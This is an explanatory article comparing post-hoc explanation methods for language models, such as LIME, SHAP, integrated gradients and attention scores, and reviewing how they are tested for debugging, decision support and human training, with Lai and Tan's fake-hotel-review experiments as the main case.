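# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods for language models across debugging, decision support and human training

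## What are post-hoc explanations of text models, and what are they used for?

A post-hoc explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output using a separate procedure, applied after training, that doesn't change the model. For text models, it is usually a feature attribution, which scores each input word by its influence on the output. Software then highlights the words with the highest scores. Developers use these highlights to look for faults in a model (debugging), decision-makers read them alongside the model's advice (decision support), and learners study them to pick up patterns the model learned from its data (human training).

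Most explanation methods are post-hoc, according to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2025). A model can instead be designed to explain itself, but this can make it less accurate. Post-hoc methods leave the model unchanged, but their explanations may be less faithful, meaning that they may not accurately reflect what the model computed. Because a separate procedure generates the explanation, it can seem plausible yet describe a computation the model never performed. Feature attributions are normally local, which means each one explains a single prediction. Some are also model-agnostic and need only the model's inputs and outputs.

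### LIME on one hotel review

Lai, Liu and Tan (2020), in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, trained two classifiers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. They used a dataset of 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, assembled by Myle Ott and colleagues. Half are genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk made up the other half. One of the fake reviews begins, "You made Chicago a wonderful stay! The room was gorgeous!" The first classifier, a linear support vector machine (SVM), has a fixed weight for each word in its vocabulary and adds up the weights of the words present in a review. It labelled 86.3% of unseen reviews correctly. The second, a transformer neural network called BERT, labelled 90.9% correctly.

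The SVM labels the Chicago review deceptive, and anyone can look up why in its table of word weights. Of the ten words in the review with the most weight, "ask", "back", "be", "Chicago", "I", "my" and "will" count towards deceptive, while "on", "that" and "very" count towards genuine. BERT has no such table. A word's contribution in BERT depends on the words around it, so a post-hoc method has to estimate the contributions for each review separately.

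Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for problems of this kind. It works as follows:

1. Write the review as a list of ones, one for each distinct word. Deleting a word turns its one into a zero.
2. Make several thousand altered copies by deleting words at random. The number of deletions is random too, so some copies lose a single word and others lose nearly everything.
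3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability it gives to "deceptive".
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original review.
5. Fit a linear model with at most K words to the weighted results, and read off its coefficients. These are the explanation.

In symbols, with $f$ for the classifier, $g$ for the linear model, $z$ for an altered copy and $z'$ for its list of ones and zeros, LIME looks for

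$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z,z'}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The sum is the squared error of the linear model, weighted by closeness. $D$ is a distance between texts (Ribeiro and colleagues suggest cosine distance), and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as copies move away from the original. $\Omega$ is infinite for any linear model with more than K words, which rules such models out. Trying every set of K words would take too long, so LIME first selects K words with the lasso, a regression method that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

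To illustrate the arithmetic with invented numbers, suppose that only "Chicago" and "very" can be removed from the review. Four versions are then possible.

| Version of the review | Classifier's probability of "deceptive" | Weight | Linear model's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both words kept | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.78 |
| "very" deleted | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| "Chicago" deleted | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.34 |
| Both deleted | 0.60 | 0.2 | 0.50 |

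The best weighted fit is 0.50 + 0.44 × "Chicago" − 0.16 × "very", so "Chicago" pushes the review towards deceptive and "very" pushes it more weakly towards genuine. The fit is imperfect because the effect of "Chicago" depends on whether "very" is present. Deleting "Chicago" lowers the probability by 0.50 if "very" is present and by 0.30 if it is not. A linear model has only one coefficient for "Chicago", and here it is closer to 0.50 because versions closer to the original get more weight.

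Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this limit. If a classifier is strongly non-linear even close to the original text, no short linear model describes it faithfully, though a developer can measure and report the misfit. The method also has practical weaknesses. A person has to choose $\sigma$, K and the number of copies, and because the deletions are random, a second run can give somewhat different coefficients.

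### SHAP, gradients and relevance propagation

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, noticed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number per feature. They then asked which numbers would satisfy three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output (local accuracy). A feature that is absent from the input must get zero. And if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, or no less, whatever else is present, its number must not fall (consistency). Only one solution meets all three: the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Their method, SHAP, treats words as players. For a text with a set $N$ of $n$ words, the value of word $i$ is

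$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

where $f(S)$ is the model's output when only the words in $S$ are present. Put plainly, add the words one at a time in every possible order, note how much the output moves when word $i$ arrives, and take the average. In the example above, "Chicago" raises the probability by 0.30 if it arrives first and by 0.50 if it arrives after "very", so its value is 0.40. The value of "very" is −0.20. Starting from the 0.60 of the version without either word, the two values lead exactly to 0.80, whereas LIME's linear model stopped at 0.78.

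An exact calculation needs the model's output for every subset of words, and a review with 50 distinct words has about a million billion subsets. Lundberg and Lee therefore proposed Kernel SHAP, which samples altered copies and runs a regression much as LIME does, but with weights they derived from the three conditions. These weights are largest for copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the words, whereas LIME gives little weight to a copy that has lost most of its words.

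LIME and Kernel SHAP run the model many times, while gradient methods use the model's internal calculations. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient is the rate at which the output changes when those numbers change slightly. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every word. The size of the gradient can be used as an unsigned score, and multiplying the gradient by the word's numbers gives a signed one.

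Plain gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the only reason that the output is 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral starting point $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

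$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, integrated gradients can use a list of zeros in place of each word as the starting point. The scores add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the starting point, and 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough in practice. Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both based on formal conditions, but they can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a starting point of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, while Shapley values split it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

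Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the model's raw score for a class and distributes it back through the network, layer by layer, to the input words. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit, for a total of 2, and the unit's relevance is 1, the inputs receive 1.5 and −0.5. Transformers complicate this procedure because they multiply computed quantities together. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to handle this. An earlier version treats the attention scores as constants, while a newer one, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the two factors, so words also receive relevance for their effect on the attention scores. Sundararajan and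 colleagues object to relevance propagation in general because it can give different explanations for two networks that compute the same function.

### Attention scores

An attention score is a weight inside a transformer that sets how much one token, a word or piece of a word, draws on another. For every layer, and for each of several parallel units in the layer called heads, the network computes a table of such scores,

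$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

where the rows of $Q$ and $K$ are learned representations of the tokens and $d_k$ is their length. Each row of $A$ adds up to one. Before anyone can display attention as an explanation, someone has to reduce all these tables to one number per word. BERT places a special token at the start of the text and classifies the text from that token's final representation, so Lai, Liu and Tan took the scores that this first token gave to each word in the last layer and averaged them over the 12 heads.

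A model computes attention scores while making its prediction, so they are not strictly post-hoc explanations. They take little extra computation to obtain and seem authoritative, but they do not necessarily measure influence. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) point out in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* that attention weights do not directly determine a model's output. Each weight multiplies another learned quantity, and the result then passes through further layers.

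The dispute over whether attention explains a model's predictions began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019). Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention scores should agree with other measures of word importance, and that different scores should lead to different predictions. Neither held consistently in their tests. On IMDb film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. In one negative review, the model put most of its attention on "waste". They constructed other scores that put the weight on "was" instead, and the prediction did not change.

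Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but rejected the argument from alternative scores. Jain and Wallace had detached the scores from the network that computes them and searched for a substitute separately for each text, which gave them a lot of freedom to find one. Nor does a second possible explanation make the first one wrong. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to produce deviant attention scores, then tested the scores by using them as fixed word weights in a much simpler classifier. On IMDb, that classifier reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.905 with the ordinary scores, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the deviant scores. On a task about types of anaemia, the deviant scores did as well as the ordinary ones. They also found that on some datasets the original networks did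 nearly as well with equal weights, so there is little point in interpreting those networks' attention.

So attention in these networks carried some information about which words mattered, but other explanations also fitted the prediction. It is unclear how far this applies to current language models. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers, which read a text in both directions and have a single attention mechanism. A transformer has many layers of attention, each with several heads.

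Evidence on transformers is less favourable to raw attention scores, but they can still be useful. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) studied which parts of a prompt influence the text that a language model generates. They treat averaged attention as unreliable because earlier work had found attention-based methods accurate for some models and highly inaccurate for others. This is partly because heads do different things. When the model Phi-3.5-mini answered a question about the shortest field goal in a football report, one head concentrated on the three field-goal distances, while two others gave high weights to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore learned a coefficient for each head by deleting random parts of many prompts and measuring the effect. The weighted combination performed as well as methods that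 run many deletions for every new text, with a fraction of the computation. It is also fully post-hoc, since a separate procedure decides after training which heads to count.

Other repairs combine attention across layers. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention tables of successive layers together to trace how information spreads. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names rollout and relevance propagation as standard methods for transformers. Relevance propagation has the better record. Arras and colleagues cite several earlier tests in which methods that use attention alone, including rollout, did worse than methods that divide up the model's output. They add that attention-based scores are typically not directly linked to any particular class.

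### From scores to highlights

Readers rarely see the numerical scores behind an explanation. Lai, Liu and Tan, for example, highlighted the ten most important words in each review, using darker shades for words that mattered more. Signed highlights also show which class a word counts towards, here green for genuine and red for deceptive. Unsigned highlights use one colour and show only that a word matters.

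The signs in an explanation can reveal the model's prediction. Anyone who sees seven red words and three green ones in the Chicago review can guess the label. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) left the signs out so they could study how explanations affect people who have not seen the prediction. LIME and SHAP highlights can be shown with or without signs, but attention scores lie between 0 and 1, so they allow only unsigned highlights. Lai, Liu and Tan found that LIME highlights of BERT helped people more than attention highlights did, but the two displays differed in whether they showed signs as well as in method.

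Which words are highlighted also depends on the explanation method. *Many Faces of Feature Importance* (Lai, Cai and Tan, 2019) lists the top ten words from one restaurant review under each of several methods. For BERT, the attention and LIME lists shared only the word "enough", and the attention list included a full stop.

Plots can make even correct scores unreadable. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, tested the standard plots for SHAP and LIME on Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, which are written from right to left. The default plots reversed the order of letters and, except in Hebrew, separated joined letters. Text-recognition software read the word labels with character error rates of 0.82 to 0.98.

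### Three uses

The same highlighted word can serve different purposes. For someone judging the Chicago review, "Chicago" in red is a reason for suspicion. A learner might infer from it that people who imagine a hotel stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention specific places. A developer might worry that the cue may be useless for hotels in Boston, since every hotel in the dataset is in Chicago.

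| Use | Who the user is | What the user must get right | When the user sees the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | A developer or tester | Whether the model has a fault, such as reliance on an accidental cue, and perhaps how to repair it | While inspecting the model, ideally before release |
| Decision support | The person who makes the decision | The case at hand, including when to overrule the model | During the decision |
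| Human training | A learner | New cases, with or without further help | Beforehand, while practising |

As an example of debugging, Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to examine a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The classifier was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". A person who knows nothing about machine learning can see that such words are a poor reason to assign a post to either class.

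That judgement depends on the user already knowing what a good reason looks like. Lai, Liu and Tan distinguish tasks in which a model emulates people, such as recognising objects, from tasks in which it may discover patterns that people do not know. When a model emulates people, explanations mainly help developers find errors, because people need little help with the task itself. Spotting fake reviews is a discovery task, so an odd-looking word might be a flaw in the model or a real pattern, and the user often has no independent way to tell. Lai, Liu and Tan watched 16 graduate students work through their tutorials. All 12 who saw highlighted examples were confused about why particular words counted as deceptive or genuine, and they made up their own reasons to help them remember the words.

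Users also differ in what they know about the model. Developers often understand its mechanism independently of any explanation, as Lai, Cai and Tan observe, but a decision-maker may know the model only through the explanation. Disagreement between methods can help a developer who wants to understand how models differ, but it leaves a decision-maker without a consistent picture of what the model relies on.

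### How researchers test explanations

Forward simulation, a common test, does not exactly match any of the three uses. A person or program receives an input, often with an explanation, and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model produced, even if the model was wrong. The SVM mislabels about one review in seven, so a participant could predict all of its outputs correctly and still misjudge every review it mislabels. Lai, Cai and Tan point out more generally that explanations which help people infer a model's predictions may not help them make better decisions.

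Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim proposed a wider classification of evaluation methods in 2017, which Lai, Cai and Tan summarise. Application-grounded evaluation measures how well experts perform the real task. In human-grounded evaluation, laypeople do a simplified task in place of the real one, such as forward simulation by crowd workers. Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. For example, a program might delete the highest-scoring words and record how far the model's confidence in its output falls, which tests faithfulness and costs very little.

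The fake-review experiments do not fit neatly into one of these classes. The participants were crowd workers, not experts, but they did the actual task of judging whether a review was genuine. Lai, Liu and Tan argue that because ordinary people face fake reviews, crowd workers are a reasonable stand-in for them, though not for judges setting bail or doctors making a diagnosis. The reviews are less natural because people wrote them on request for a study, and Lai, Liu and Tan caution that such writing may differ from deception with malicious intent.

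## Why are comparisons across uses so rare?

Few researchers test explanations on people, and fewer try the same methods in debugging, decision support and human training. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the Scopus database. Only 253 had terms for human evaluation in the title or abstract, and 128 of those reported a study with people, which is 0.7% of the total. The true share is probably higher, since the search missed papers that described their human studies in other terms. Suh and colleagues cite an earlier survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 conference papers, one in five of which evaluated explanations with users.

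Even a study with human participants may not test explanations in use. In many of the 128 papers, participants only judged whether an output was explainable or whether it was better than an obviously flawed alternative. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part.

### Benchmarks measure properties of explanations

Most comparisons of explanation methods run without users. Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared LIME, a sampled version of Shapley values, occlusion (blanking out one word at a time) and three gradient methods. They used three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews and of tweets. For each task they trained three kinds of neural network, one of them BERT. They scored five properties:

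- **Agreement with human rationales:** whether the method ranks highly the words that annotators had marked as reasons for the correct label.
- **Confidence indication:** how well a simple regression can predict the model's confidence from the word scores.
- **Faithfulness:** how much the model's performance drops as a program masks 10%, 20% and so on of the words, starting with the highest-scoring.
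- **Rationale consistency:** whether two models with similar internal activations for a text also receive similar explanations for it.
- **Dataset consistency:** whether two texts that produce similar activations in one model receive similar explanations.

Averaged over the five properties, a gradient method ranked first or second in all nine combinations of task and network, and LIME ranked first in two. But a gradient method produces many numbers per word, and the scores depended heavily on how Atanasova and colleagues combined them into one. For BERT on the sentence-pair task, gradient times input scored 0.796 when they used the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares) and 0.364 when they used the average. Assigning random scores to words gave 0.201.

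That choice also affects what a user can see. A length is never negative, so the better-scoring version allows only unsigned highlights. Lai, Liu and Tan found that people judged fake reviews more accurately with signed highlights than with unsigned ones. A benchmark of this kind can therefore favour a version that lacks the signs users need, and its five scores would not show the problem.

Atanasova and colleagues left users out because, they argue, annotators in earlier human evaluations often disagreed with one another and mostly rewarded explanations that looked reasonable. This is a fair objection to asking people for their opinion of an explanation. It is a much weaker objection to measuring whether people perform a task better, such as identifying fake hotel reviews, because the correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

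Later benchmarks cover more methods and measures but leave the same gap. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) present *EvalxNLP*, a software package that scores eight methods on faithfulness, plausibility (agreement with words that people marked) and complexity (how widely the scores spread over the words). They tried it on film reviews with the model XLM-RoBERTa. SHAP was best on all three plausibility measures and integrated gradients on both complexity measures. They name DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods, as the most faithful, but it was best on only one of the four faithfulness measures, while plain gradients were best on two and LIME on one. Twenty people also rated how usable and satisfying the software was, but nobody measured whether the explanations helped them do anything.

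Work on large language models continues this pattern. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) scores methods, including a version of LIME, on plausibility and faithfulness. Its faithfulness test checks whether a model can still produce its output from the selected sentences alone, and how much the output changes when those sentences are removed.

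### Methods disagree about which words matter

Explanation methods do not all highlight much the same words, so researchers cannot assume that results from an experiment with one method apply to the rest. In one restaurant review, the ten-word lists from BERT's attention and LIME shared only one word. For other models, the lists from built-in word importance and LIME shared five words for the SVM, five for an LSTM (an older type of neural network) with attention, and nine for XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Lai, Cai and Tan measured this overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two lists together. It is 0.82 (9/11) for XGBoost and 0.05 (1/19) for BERT.

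Lai, Cai and Tan repeated the comparison on restaurant reviews, film-review sentences and the fake hotel reviews. The methods agreed least on the neural networks. Because LIME and SHAP both divide a prediction into additive word scores, they expected the two to resemble each other more than either resembled the built-in scores, but this did not consistently happen. Comparing only the top one or two words did not reliably raise agreement. Two models that gave a review the same label did not always overlap more in their important words than two models that gave it different labels.

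An experiment with LIME highlights of an SVM is therefore weak evidence about SHAP highlights of BERT, so researchers have to treat each pairing of method and model as a separate condition. It is less clear how much this matters to users. Lai, Cai and Tan compared lists of words and left the effect on people to later work, and two quite different lists could be equally helpful.

Methods can also disagree about whether a feature is evidence for or against an outcome. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods' explanations of a single diabetes prediction based on medical measurements. The patient's body mass index counted against diabetes under SHAP but for it under integrated gradients.

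Part of the disagreement comes from the methods rather than the text. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and a newer version, ModernBERT, on random strings of full stops and commas with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased method should rank each position and each mark as most important about equally often. For ModernBERT, plain gradients strongly favoured the start of the string. Integrated gradients treated positions more evenly but favoured full stops over commas.

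Kamp and colleagues also found that the method which differed most from the others was the most biased, so an outlier may deserve suspicion. But agreement between methods does not show that they are right. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) scored internal features of a language model instead of words, and measured each feature's effect on the output. The attribution methods agreed with one another fairly well, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80, but poorly with the measured effects.

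### Each use has its own users and outcomes

Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate how important 12 qualities of an explanation are in different situations. Three of the situations correspond roughly to debugging, decision support and human training. These are some of the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5.

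| Quality of the explanation | Improving a model | Supporting a decision | Learning about a domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.20 |
| Stable across similar cases | 4.27 | 3.83 | 4.17 |
| Shows the model's uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.26 | 3.83 |
| Answers follow-up questions | 3.33 | 4.29 | 3.86 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.67 | 3.11 | 4.00 |

These are opinions from a small sample, and many of the individual differences could be chance. Still, the experts' priorities varied significantly with the situation. They rated answering follow-up questions highest for decisions and near the bottom for improving a model, and a static list of highlighted words does not answer such questions.

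The measured outcomes differ even more than the priorities. An experiment on debugging might count the faults that people find or measure the model's accuracy after they repair it, and the experimenter usually has to plant a fault to know whether anyone found it. Experiments on decision support measure the accuracy of people's decisions and their reliance on the model. Experiments on human training measure people's accuracy on new cases, perhaps after the explanations are removed. There is no agreed way to compare finding one more fault with making five more correct decisions in a hundred, and repairing one fault could correct thousands of later predictions or almost none.

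Researchers can run forward simulation with any explanation method and score the results on one scale. In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) report that language researchers more commonly use simplified tasks like this, but cite evidence from Buçinca and colleagues that such tasks poorly predict success in real use. Boyd-Graber and colleagues recommend naming the intended user and goal first, then choosing the task, measures and participants. This makes each study more relevant to its own use, but it doesn't put results from different uses on the same scale.

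### Tasks that suit debugging rarely suit decision support

Researchers could at least hold the task constant and vary the use. Lai, Liu and Tan's distinction between emulating and discovering tasks shows why this is hard. People supply the correct labels for an emulating task. The labels for a discovering task come from events, such as whether a defendant released on bail commits a crime, so a model may outperform people at it.

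Emulating tasks suit debugging, because people can recognise a bad reason. But they work poorly in experiments on decision support, because participants who are nearly always right unaided have little room to improve. Discovering tasks leave plenty of room for improvement, but participants struggle to tell the model's flaws from real clues.

Property benchmarks and user experiments also use different tasks. Measuring agreement with human rationales requires people who can mark the right words, so Atanasova and colleagues and EvalxNLP use sentiment, hate speech and sentence-pair tasks. Lai, Liu and Tan observe that decision-support experiments tend to use tasks that people find hard. As a result, a method's benchmark score and its effect on users are usually measured on different kinds of text.

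Lai, Liu and Tan describe emulating and discovering tasks as ends of a continuum, since a model that emulates experts can teach novices something new. They also expect that people could sometimes correct a model on a discovering task. For example, a mention of Chicago in a review of a New York hotel might be a specific comparison rather than a sign that the review was made up. A comparison across uses would probably work best with a task between these ends, which participants do moderately well and can partly explain.

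### A full comparison needs thousands of people

A modest design with five explanation methods, three uses, two tasks and two models has 5 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 60 conditions. Lai, Liu and Tan assigned 80 people to each condition, and each person judged 20 reviews. At that rate, the 60-condition design would need 4,800 people, more than three times the 1,440 in their three experiments combined.

Suppose that accuracy is near 60%, roughly what their participants achieved after a tutorial and without further help. With $n$ people per cell, $m$ items per person and accuracy $p$, the smallest gap between two cells that an experiment will detect four times out of five (80% power, with the usual 5% significance level) is about

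$$\delta = (1.96+0.84)\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{nm}}$$

For 80 people and 20 items, this is 2.8 × √(0.48/1600) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. The number of people needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so smaller gaps quickly become expensive to detect. The last column below uses the pay in Lai, Liu and Tan's experiments, $2.50 plus five cents per correct answer, or about $3.10 per person.

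| Gap to detect | People per cell | People in 60 cells | Participants' pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 points | 80 | 4,800 | $15,000 |
| 2 points | 470 | 28,200 | $87,000 |

The formula allows only for sampling noise and treats all 1,600 answers in a cell as independent. Real needs are higher, for several reasons:

- Some people are better at the task than others, so one person's answers resemble each other. A correlation of just 0.05 between them would nearly double the number of people needed (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95). Differences in difficulty between reviews can add further noise.
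- Five methods make ten pairs. Correcting for ten comparisons, by the simple Bonferroni rule, raises the numbers by about 70%.
- To learn whether one method's lead over another changes with the use, a researcher has to compare two gaps, each with its own noise. With 80 people per cell, the smallest detectable change is about 7 points, even if both uses have the same scale.

A well-funded laboratory could afford this pay. But the calculation is based on crowd workers filling every cell. Debugging may need people who can inspect and repair a model, and medical decisions need doctors. Such participants cost far more and are hard to recruit by the hundred. Suh and colleagues noticed several studies with only two or three domain experts.

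### What practitioners use instead

Practitioners have to choose a method without such comparisons. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 experts from companies and universities between December 2023 and September 2024. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods, and some had used more than one. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues attribute the popularity of SHAP and LIME to their wide use in the research literature, and add that most of the experts' projects involved classification, which suits both methods.

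The experts' most common motive was to justify a model's outputs to users, clients or regulators. Several wanted to debug a model, and one mentioned extracting knowledge from it. Justification doesn't quite fit any of the three uses. An explanation can reassure a client without improving decisions, which may be one reason there has been little demand for tests of usefulness.

However, 11 of the 15 experts said the methods they used were not sufficient for their goals. They found it hard to judge the quality of explanations, and some complained that they had no benchmarks for comparing methods. The sample is small because only 15 of the roughly 95 people approached took part. The interviews also predate much of the current use of large language models. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues expected practitioners to move away from SHAP and LIME for these models because of the computation these methods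 require.

### Are cheap property tests a reasonable first filter?

A defender of the benchmarks could reply that researchers don't need to try every method on people. A program can test faithfulness in hours, and only the methods that pass need user experiments. Liao and colleagues' survey gives this some support, because both experts and 32 crowd workers gave faithfulness the highest overall rating. The argument is particularly good for debugging, since an explanation that misdescribes the model is a poor guide to its faults.

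Faithfulness has no single agreed test. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes several that are not equivalent. One checks whether the word scores add up to the change in the model's output. Integrated gradients and SHAP pass this test by construction, but that guarantees little about how well they work in use. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that methods with this property and linearity, including both of these, can do no better than random guessing at tasks such as identifying a spurious feature. Other tests change parts of the input and measure the effect on the output. Rawal and colleagues object that LIME and SHAP work in much the same way, so these tests may favor methods that share their assumptions.

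A method can also pass a filter on one dataset and fail it on another. In Atanasova and colleagues' results for BERT on film reviews, sampled Shapley values averaged 0.481 over the five properties, below the 0.517 for random scores. On tweets they averaged 0.667, against 0.185 for random scores. Filtering on film reviews alone would have discarded a method that did well on tweets.

Property tests are therefore most defensible as a way to reject methods that fail on the task and model planned for the user experiment. They are a poor basis for ranking the remaining methods, especially for decision support and human training, where a simpler or signed display may matter more than a small advantage in faithfulness. Rejecting three of five methods this way would reduce the design from 60 cells to 24, and from 4,800 people to 1,920. Simulated users might reduce it further.

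## Do explanations help people decide whether a review is fake?

Lai and Tan tested whether explanations help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Highlighting the words that most influenced a model's prediction improved people's accuracy slightly, and showing the prediction itself improved it more. Showing both improved accuracy further, but mainly because people followed the model more often, and they became hardly any better at noticing its mistakes.

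### The hotel reviews

In *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011) built the first half of the dataset. To get reviews that were certain to be fake, they paid 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a dollar each to write one. Each worker had to imagine working in a hotel's marketing department for a boss who wanted a realistic, flattering review. For the genuine reviews, they started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same 20 Chicago hotels. They kept five-star reviews in English, dropped very short ones and those by first-time reviewers, and chose 400 with lengths similar to the fakes. These filters made hidden fakes less likely but could not rule them out.

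The other 800 reviews, all negative, followed in 2013. According to *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021), the genuine ones came from six sites, including Expedia and Yelp, although Lai and Tan's description suggests that all the genuine reviews in the dataset came from TripAdvisor.

Three students judged 160 of the positive reviews for Ott and colleagues. They were right 53.1%, 56.9% and 61.9% of the time, and only the best did significantly better than guessing. All three tended to believe what they read, and one called fewer than 12% of the reviews fake. Classifiers that used the words in a review were right nearly 90% of the time, even on hotels that were not in their training data.

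Words such as "Chicago", "my", "husband" and "luxury" pointed to a fake, while "location", "floor", "bathroom" and "small" pointed to a genuine review. Ott and colleagues suggest that people who invent a stay struggle to give spatial details. The result for "my" was more surprising, because earlier research had found that liars refer to themselves less. A reader who sees "my" highlighted may therefore not know whether it suggests a fake or a genuine review, or may guess wrongly.

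### How the experiment worked

Lai and Tan trained a linear SVM on 80% of the reviews, and it labelled 87% of the remaining 320 correctly. They then recruited Mechanical Turk workers in the United States and assigned 80 of them to each of nine conditions. Each worker practised on three reviews, seeing the correct answer after each, and then judged 20 new ones. Workers earned a dollar plus two cents per correct answer.

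Four conditions hid the model's prediction:

- **Control:** the review and nothing else.
- **Highlight:** the ten words with the largest weights in the model, all in one colour.
- **Heatmap:** the same ten words, with darker shades of blue for larger weights.
- **Examples:** the most similar genuine review and the most similar fake review from the training data.

The other five groups saw the model's prediction. One saw only the prediction, and another also read that the model was about 87% accurate. A third also saw the heatmap, a fourth the two examples, and a fifth a heatmap that highlighted the same number of words, chosen at random.

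The experiment compared two displays of a linear model's weights with a display of similar examples. Lai and Tan did not test LIME or attention scores. The weights are part of the SVM, so highlights based on them are not strictly post-hoc explanations. The results also may not apply to LIME, which can highlight different words for the same model.

### Accuracy in the nine conditions

*Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) reprints the study with the values behind its charts. Reliance is the share of cases in which a person gave the same answer as the model.

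| Help given | Accuracy | Reliance | Reliance when the model was right | Reliance when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 51.1% | – | – | – |
| Examples | 54.4% | – | – | – |
| Highlight | 55.9% | – | – | – |
| Heatmap | 57.6% | – | – | – |
| Prediction | 61.9% | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% |
| Prediction + random heatmap | 69.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% |
| Prediction + examples | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% |
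| Prediction + heatmap | 72.5% | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% |
| Prediction + stated accuracy | 74.6% | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% |

When participants did not see the model's prediction, both kinds of highlighting gave small but statistically significant gains over the control condition. The gain from examples narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056). The heatmap was not significantly better than plain highlights or examples, so these results are not grounds for ranking the three.

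Much of even the small gain from highlights may have come from the practice reviews. One practice review was a fake with many highlighted instances of "my", and a participant described looking for the same pattern in later reviews. Lai and Tan suspect that highlights might not have helped at all without this practice. They suggest teaching people what the important words mean, an idea that Lai, Liu and Tan tested in their 2020 study of tutorials.

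When people also saw the model's prediction, those shown the heatmap scored 2.8 points higher than those shown examples, a gap too small to detect reliably with groups of 80 people. People who saw examples without a prediction took 14.4 minutes on average, compared with about 11 minutes across all nine conditions.

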